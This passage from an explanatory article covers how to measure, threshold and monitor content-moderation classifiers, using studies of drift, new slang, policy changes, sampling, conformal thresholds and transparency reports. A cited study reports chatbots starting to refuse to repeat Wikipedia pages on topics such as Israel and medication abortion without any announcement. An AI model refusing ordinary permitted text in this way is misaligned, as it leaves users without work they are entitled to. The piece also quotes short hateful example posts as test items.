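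The effect could appear within months. UDDIA is a recent method for making language models less toxic. When the researchers rescored the same UDDIA outputs, the average score of the worst text per prompt fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. Anyone comparing a new method's fresh scores with UDDIA's published ones would have credited the new method with an improvement that came from a change in Perspective.

Perspective is closing, but other services can change in the same way. Hartmann and colleagues point out that customers access OpenAI's moderation model through a name ending in "latest", and that the model behind that name may change.

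Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, tracked such changes by sending the same 3,121 Wikipedia pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint every week and asking chatbots to repeat them every two weeks. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1, as OpenAI had announced. But without any announcement, GPT-4.1 began refusing many more pages about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing pages about medication abortion in September.

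The pages never changed, so the cause must be in the systems, but the test can't show whether a company changed its policy deliberately. Refusals are also a noisy measure of moderation. In the first run, the stated reason for 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals was the length of the text.

Retraining a classifier to keep up with changes in users' language can also create new errors. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites work by Chen (2025) on the risk that moderation models lose earlier abilities when developers adapt them to new policies and threats.

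### New words

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Most models' F1 on hateful posts fell over the period, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The researchers suggest that models rely on older meanings of words. "Gammon", for example, meant ham before it became a political insult.

But the base rate also changed. One model, FLAN-T5-small, apparently labelled every post harmless. The F1 of such a model on harmless posts is $2q/(1+q)$, where $q$ is the share of posts that are harmless. Its scores of 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022 imply that the hateful share fell from about 50% to 29%. With those shares, the other models' F1 scores imply roughly these rates:

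| Model | Recall, 2017 | Recall, 2022 | False positives, 2017 | False positives, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 81% | 31% | 36% |
| Perspective | 35% | 34% | 8% | 8% |
| mT0-large | 49% | 49% | 44% | 44% |

The 2017 figures are rough because, judging from the scores, the sample was only about 100 posts. Still, they show little sign that these three models got worse at recognising hate. If GPT-4o's two rates had stayed the same, its F1 would still have fallen to about 0.63. The test is also weak evidence about slang that appears after a model's training, since all the models with a known cutoff had training data from 2021 or later.

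A second experiment gives better evidence that new words cause errors. The researchers took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a recently coined word, keeping the meaning the same. Six of the 20 models classified more than 10% of the sentences differently after the change. The figure was 9.4% for GPT-4o and 2.9% for Perspective.

Old words with new meanings are harder to handle because the old meaning usually survives. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) compiled 19 English words with both innocent and derogatory senses, including "snowflake" and "ratchet", and checked them against newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and online posts from 2001 to 2024. A classifier that never learns the misogynistic sense of "ratchet" will miss the insult, but if it learns to treat the word as an insult, it may start flagging mechanics' posts about the tool. Changing the threshold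 can only reduce one of these errors by increasing the other.

### New rules

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a platform changes its policy. Annotators sorted 4,000 prompts and chatbot answers into five levels of severity, from benign to extreme. A strict policy banned everything above benign, a moderate one also allowed low-severity content, and a loose one banned only the top two levels.

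Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was 19.2% lower under the loose policy than under the strict one, even with a new threshold chosen for each policy. GPT-5, which received written rules instead of a threshold, scored more than 8% lower under its worst policy than under its best.

Part of this drop again comes from the base rate. Half of the texts are benign and the rest are spread evenly over the other four levels, so 50% count as harmful under the strict policy but only 25% under the loose one. If a classifier had a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 15% under both policies, its F1 would still fall from 0.85 to 0.74.

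The rest probably arises because the scores measure confidence, not severity. If a mild violation and an extreme one both score 0.99, no threshold will allow the first and block the second.

Ding and colleagues trained a model, FlexGuard, to score severity from 0 to 100, and they suggest thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for the three policies. They report that it was more accurate and more consistent across policies than existing guard models. But severity is difficult to label. The category and severity labels that a language model proposed for their test matched the human annotators' labels on only 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of answers.

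## Testing a threshold before and after deployment

Error rates depend on a site's own posts and rules, so an operator needs to measure them there before trusting a threshold. For example, members of an imagined gaming forum write 100,000 posts a week. Of these, 0.29% are hateful, the rate Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter, but the staff don't yet know their forum's rate. Members joke and trade insults, and on one board they write in character as knights, orcs and villains.

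### State the policy and the costs

The forum bans posts that demean people because of a protected characteristic, even in a joke. It allows swearing, insults between friends, dark jokes that don't belittle anyone, quotations that report or condemn abuse, and threats from one fictional character to another.

When the classifier flags a post, the forum will hide it until a moderator has read it, usually within an hour. The staff consider leaving a hateful post up 19 times as bad as delaying a harmless post by an hour. By the cost rule, they should hide posts with at least a 5% chance of being hateful. Moderators can read about 1,000 hidden posts a week, so the staff also limit the false-positive rate to 1%. They write down these costs and limits before seeing any results, because people can easily find costs that justify a threshold they already like.

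### Draw a sample from live posts

To find 100 hateful posts in a random sample, the staff would have to label about 34,500 posts (100 / 0.0029). At 100 posts an hour, that would take one person 345 hours. If the classifier caught half of the 100, the margin of error on its recall would still be about 10 percentage points either way.

Harmless posts are much easier to find. To estimate a rate $p$ to within a margin $m$ with 95% confidence takes about

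$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

posts. For a false-positive rate of 1% and a margin of half a point, $n$ is about 1,500.

The staff can find hateful posts more cheaply by sampling high-scoring posts more heavily. They save four weeks of posts, divide them into bands by score and label 10,000:

| Score band | Posts | Labelled | Hateful posts found | Posts each label represents | Estimated hateful posts |
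|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 130 | 4 | 520 |
| Next 9% | 36,000 | 3,000 | 30 | 12 | 360 |
| Bottom 90% | 360,000 | 6,000 | 5 | 60 | 300 |
| Total | 400,000 | 10,000 | 165 | – | 1,180 |

A random sample of 10,000 posts would have contained about 29 hateful ones instead of 165. The last column corrects for the uneven sampling by weighting each hateful post found by the number of posts it represents.

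If the forum flagged only the top band, its recall would be 520 / 1,180, or 44%. Without the weights, the same labels would give an estimate of 79%. If the staff had skipped the bottom band to save time, they would have estimated 59%, because they would have missed the hateful posts that the classifier scores as safe.

The bottom band also accounts for much of the uncertainty about recall. The five hateful posts found there are consistent with about 100 to 700 in the whole band, which would put recall between 53% and 33%. Any extra labelling should therefore start with low-scoring posts.

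*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that Pinterest uses every day. Posts with more views and higher risk scores are more likely to be sampled, and a small added constant keeps low-scoring posts in the draw. Using the scores found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels.

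When Dobi and colleagues made the classifier's scores much less accurate in a simulation, the method's estimates stayed correct on average, but their confidence intervals widened by 63%. Favouring high-scoring posts too strongly in the sample also widened the intervals. Raising the scores to the fourth power made the intervals 2.9 times as wide as using the scores unchanged, because each of the few low-scoring posts in the sample then represented a very large number of others.

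### Label posts with their context

Three moderators label each post after seeing the thread, any picture and the recent exchanges between the people involved. They don't see the classifier's score, which could influence them. The staff keep all three votes and record the framing separately from the verdict, so that a post isn't counted as hateful just because it is sarcastic.

A language model could do much of this work. At Pinterest, one labels over a million items a day at about 5% of the cost of human review. But when harm is rare, even a low false-positive rate distorts the results. If a labeller catches a share $r$ of hateful posts and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, the share it calls hateful is

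$$\theta_L=r\theta+f(1-\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the true share. With $r$ at 90% and $f$ at 1%, the labeller would report that 1.26% of the forum's posts are hateful, over four times the true rate. Solving the equation for $\theta$ recovers the right answer:

$$\theta=\frac{\theta_L-f}{r-f}$$

However, this only works if the staff know $f$ almost exactly. If a human-labelled sample put $f$ at 0.8% instead of 1%, the corrected estimate would be 0.51% instead of 0.29%. For hate this rare, it is safer to have moderators read every post the model flags as hateful and a sample of the rest.

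Correction works better when the thing being measured is more common. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a small human-labelled set to correct a language model's judgements when testing whether a system's error rate is below a limit. Suppose the forum wants to show that its classifier makes the wrong decision on fewer than 10% of the posts that members report. Moderators check 400 decisions, and the language model checks the same 400 and another 10,000. Compared with the moderators, it notices 90% of the wrong decisions and objects to 5% of the right ones. If exactly 10% of decisions were wrong, it would therefore object to

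$$0.05\times0.90+0.90\times0.10=13.5\%$$

of them. The method then subtracts a margin for chance in both sets of labels. To keep the risk of wrongly passing the classifier at about 5%, the language model would have to object to fewer than about 11.5% of the 10,000 decisions.

In this example, the 10,000 extra labels barely help. They reduce the standard error of the estimated error rate from 1.5 percentage points, using the moderators' 400 labels alone, to 1.4. If the language model marked only 1% of right decisions as wrong, the standard error would fall to 0.8 points. A more accurate labeller would therefore help more here than additional labels.

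Feng and colleagues warn that their method becomes less reliable when errors are rare or the human-labelled set is tiny. Using the same human labels to choose the language model and to correct it can also invalidate the guarantee. An average correction can hide large differences between framings, such as GPT-4.1's much higher false-positive rate on sarcasm in the Turkish test, so the forum should estimate its labeller's errors separately for each framing.

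### Set the threshold on some posts and measure it on others

A threshold usually performs better on the posts used to choose it than on new posts. The staff therefore set the threshold using 1,999 harmless posts from the fortnight before the four-week sample, and use the four-week sample only to measure the results.

They use a conformal method, which turns a set of past scores into a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. To limit false positives to a share $\alpha$, they sort the scores of $n$ harmless posts from lowest to highest and take the one at position

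$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,999 posts and a limit of 1%, this is the 1,980th score, and the forum flags anything higher. If a new harmless post comes from the same stream, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 2,000 positions among and around the old scores. Only 20 of those positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false flag is 1%.

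The guarantee holds on average over repeated samples. With a single sample of 1,999 posts, the true false-positive rate will usually be between 0.6% and 1.5%.

With the threshold exactly at the bottom of the top score band, the forum would have flagged 4,000 posts in the four-week sample, of which about 3,480 were harmless. The false-positive rate would be 0.87%, which is within the limit, and recall would be the 44% calculated earlier. The staff should also check that about 5% or more of the posts just above the threshold are hateful, as the cost rule requires.

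A conformal limit on false positives doesn't guarantee that the classifier catches much toxic text. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, applied the method to Detoxify with a false positive limit of 10%, and the classifier caught 70% of toxic Wikipedia comments. With those error rates on the gaming forum, only about one flag in 50 would be right.

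Another version of the method returns a set of possible labels. On average, these sets contain the true label at least as often as the chosen confidence level requires (*A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, 2024). A post whose set contains both "toxic" and "not toxic" is an obvious candidate for human review.

### Test each framing separately

The overall rates mostly reflect plain posts, so the staff build a test set for each difficult framing, with both harmless and hateful examples:

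| Framing | Harmless | Hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | "Brilliant patch. Now nothing works." | "Great, a woman's leading the raid. What could go wrong?" |
| Dark joke | A dialysis patient: "My kidneys quit before my teammates did." | "Wheelchair users should get their own ramp, straight into the lava." |
| Banter | "Same time tomorrow, you deaf old sod?", to a deaf friend who replies in kind | The same words, to a deaf stranger who has asked the writer to stop |
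| Quotation | "He told me to go back to my own country. Please ban him." | "As my uncle says, 'that lot are vermin'. Wise man." |
| Role-play | "Your village burns at dawn, elf." | "My orc thinks real-life Muslims like you should leave this server." |

No text-only classifier can classify both banter posts correctly, but the staff keep both in the test because the policy treats them differently. A company testing a guard model would use similar pairs of prompts, such as a harmless and a harmful request for a detective story.

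Random sampling can't fill these sets. If one hateful post in ten is sarcastic, finding 100 sarcastic hateful posts would take about 345,000 random posts. The staff instead search old reports and moderators' decisions, and write some examples themselves. Unlike DynaHate's annotators, they don't try to find posts that the classifier gets wrong, because that would exaggerate the error rates.

With 100 hateful and 400 harmless examples per framing, recall has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, and a false-positive rate of 10% has a margin of about 3. The staff take each framing's share of harmless posts from the live sample, because the test sets don't show how common it is. Suppose they find this:

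| Framing | Share of harmless posts | False-positive rate | Recall | Wrong flags per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 90% | 0.4% | 50% | 360 |
| Sarcasm | 6% | 3% | 20% | 180 |
| Role-play | 2% | 9% | 30% | 180 |
| Banter | 1% | 5% | 40% | 50 |
| Dark joke | 0.5% | 12% | 25% | 60 |
| Quotation | 0.5% | 8% | 45% | 40 |

The forum as a whole meets its 1% limit, but the classifier hides about one in eleven harmless role-play posts and misses four in five sarcastic hateful posts. Tehabsim and colleagues similarly recommend reporting a jailbreak detector's recall for each type of attack at a stated false-positive rate.

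### When to use separate thresholds

One threshold is enough if, everywhere it is used, a score means the same thing and mistakes do the same harm. On the role-play board, the score clearly means something different. Suppose members post 10 hateful messages there each week, and the classifier flags 3 of them along with 180 harmless posts. Under 2% of its flags are then correct. The cost rule requires even the least certain flag to have at least a 5% chance of being correct.

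A higher threshold on that board might cut the false-positive rate to 1% and recall to 15%. The forum would then wrongly hide about 20 posts a week there instead of 180, and catch one or two hateful posts instead of three.

People who want to post abuse may move to the board or start calling themselves orcs. If 50 hateful posts a week moved there from places where the classifier catches half of them, it would miss 17 or 18 more each week than it does now. The staff would have to keep measuring how much hate the board contains and lower the board's threshold again if the amount rose.

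They should also base any exception on the board, which has its own members and moderators, rather than on a marker in the text, because anyone can add "/s" or "in character" to an insult.

A separate threshold for each group needs its own data. Angelopoulos and Bates describe running the conformal method separately within each group, so that the guarantee holds for every group. With a 1% limit, each group needs at least 99 harmless posts. With exactly 99, the threshold is the highest score among them and so depends on a single post, which is why it would be better to use many more.

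### Run the classifier silently first

For two weeks, the classifier scores every new post and records which ones it would have hidden, without hiding any. The staff expect about 1,000 flags a week. If it flags 1,900 in the second week, they can tell something is wrong without labelling new posts. Even if the classifier caught all of the roughly 290 hateful posts, about 1,600 flags would be mistakes, a false-positive rate of 1.6%.

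The staff read some of the flagged posts and find the cause, a new expansion whose villains are called the Savages. They collect harmless posts about the expansion, set the threshold again and repeat the silent run.

The forum first hides flagged posts in a random tenth of threads and compares members' behaviour and complaints there with those in the other threads, because a silent run can't show how members will react when their posts are hidden. It also records the exact version of the classifier, so staff can tell a change in the model from a change in the posts.

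### Keep checking after launch

Moderators read every hidden post, so the forum can calculate precision each week without extra labelling. Recall is harder to track because the missed posts are among those nobody has checked. Labelling 1,500 posts a week from the bottom band would uncover only about five hateful ones in four weeks, too few to detect anything but a large change.

The conformal guarantee can also fail after launch, because it depends on new posts resembling the old ones. Suppose a tournament raises role-play from 2% to 10% of harmless posts, and the error rate for each framing stays the same under the forum's single threshold. The overall false-positive rate would still rise from 0.87% to about 1.5%.

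If the staff know the new mix, they can restore the guarantee by giving each old role-play post about five times its former weight when they calculate the threshold. But reweighting can't account for new slang that appears in none of the old posts. For gradual changes, Angelopoulos and Bates suggest giving recent posts more weight, although the threshold then relies on fewer posts.

Automatic monitors can suggest when to check. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, compare new texts with older ones using five monitors:

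- Global drift measures changes in the frequency of short strings of letters.
- Identity-harm drift measures changes in the amount and intensity of attacks on identity groups.
- Uncertainty drift measures whether more scores are close to 0.5.
- Toxic-risk drift measures changes in the average score and the share of texts flagged.
- False-negative-risk drift measures changes in the share of all texts that are toxic but missed.

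If any monitor exceeds its limit, the system retrains the classifier on 800 recent texts, chosen mainly because the classifier mislabelled them or had low confidence in its labels. On later comments from Civil Comments, global drift stayed well below its limit, but attacks on identity groups and missed toxic comments increased enough to trigger retraining. A monitor of general vocabulary would not have detected these increases.

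Because any one measurement is enough to trigger an alarm, false alarms can also be frequent. The five monitors use seven measurements. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given week, independently of the others, about 30% of weeks would have at least one. The forum could respond to an alarm by labelling more posts, and retrain only if the new labels confirmed a problem.

The largest improvement came when Xin and colleagues moved a classifier trained on Jigsaw comments to the DynaHate dataset. Retraining raised the share of toxic texts it caught from 71.1% to 85.2%. But the false-positive rate also rose, from about 63% to 71%, based on the published accuracy and missed-toxicity figures. The retrained classifier separates toxic from harmless texts somewhat better, but still flags most harmless ones.

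Much of the rise in recall may have come from a new threshold. The researchers chose thresholds to reach a recall of 0.85 where possible, using Jigsaw comments for the original classifier and DynaHate texts for the retrained one. They didn't test the original classifier with a threshold chosen on DynaHate. Retraining on 800 random texts, balanced between toxic and harmless, raised recall to 0.817, so the careful choice of texts accounts for only about a quarter of the gain.

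The experiment also used the true labels to measure missed toxicity and to select texts for retraining. A live forum gets such labels late and for only some posts. Xin and colleagues suggest using delayed reviews or disagreement between models instead, but they haven't tested the system with either.

### What appeals and reports can show

Members who appeal probably aren't typical of everyone whose posts the forum removes, but their appeals can still set a minimum on the forum's errors. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) work out the logic in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* but don't test it on data.

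Suppose the forum removes 6,000 posts in a year and reverses 240 of those removals on appeal, using the original evidence and the same rules. If all the reversals were correct, at least 4% of the removals were wrong. If the forum's limit was 3%, it exceeded that limit unless more than a quarter of the reversals were mistakes or goodwill gestures. If it had reversed only 60 removals, the true error rate could still be far above 1%, since many people don't appeal. Granting fewer appeals would also lower the reversal rate without correcting any mistakes.

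User reports give a similar limit on recall. If moderators confirm 2,000 reports of hateful posts that the classifier had left up, its recall can't exceed 5,760 / (5,760 + 2,000), or 74%. Recall estimated from the forum's own sample, which includes posts that nobody reported, was only 44%.

Agarwal and colleagues cite European Commission figures showing that, over two years, users in the European Union contested about 165 million moderation decisions and platforms reversed about 30% of them. Those nearly 50 million reversals were admitted errors or changes of mind. The 30% covers only contested decisions, so it isn't the error rate for all moderation decisions.

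### Official accuracy figures

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* introduced a common format for these reports, with data collection starting in July 2025 and the first reports due in early 2026. Very large platforms report twice a year, according to the Commission's *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act*.

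In the template, platforms are asked to report accuracy, precision and recall, and to explain how they calculated them. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the template doesn't define accuracy, so a platform could base the figure on how few decisions users overturned. Platforms also don't have to set a target in advance, so readers have no target to check the results against.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first figures from eight platforms. If a platform's accuracy $A$, precision $P$ and recall $R$ all describe the same set of content, they also reveal what share of it broke the rules:

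$$\pi=\frac{1-A}{(1-R)+R\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right)}$$

Applying this to the reported figures gives the last column:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 7% |
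| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 74% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible (145%) |

Content that breaks the rules is rare, so Facebook could miss almost half of it and still have perfect accuracy, and YouTube could miss nearly all of it and still have 98.9% accuracy. A classifier that flagged nothing on the gaming forum would be 99.7% accurate.

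The last column suggests that the platforms measured very different sets of content. TikTok's figures fit a set in which almost everything broke the rules, which would be of little use for estimating how often its systems wrongly flag ordinary videos. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set.

The reports also vary in how many languages they cover. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven and Pinterest none. The template doesn't break results down by framing, so even a complete report could fail to show that a classifier works well on plain abuse but misses most sarcastic hate.
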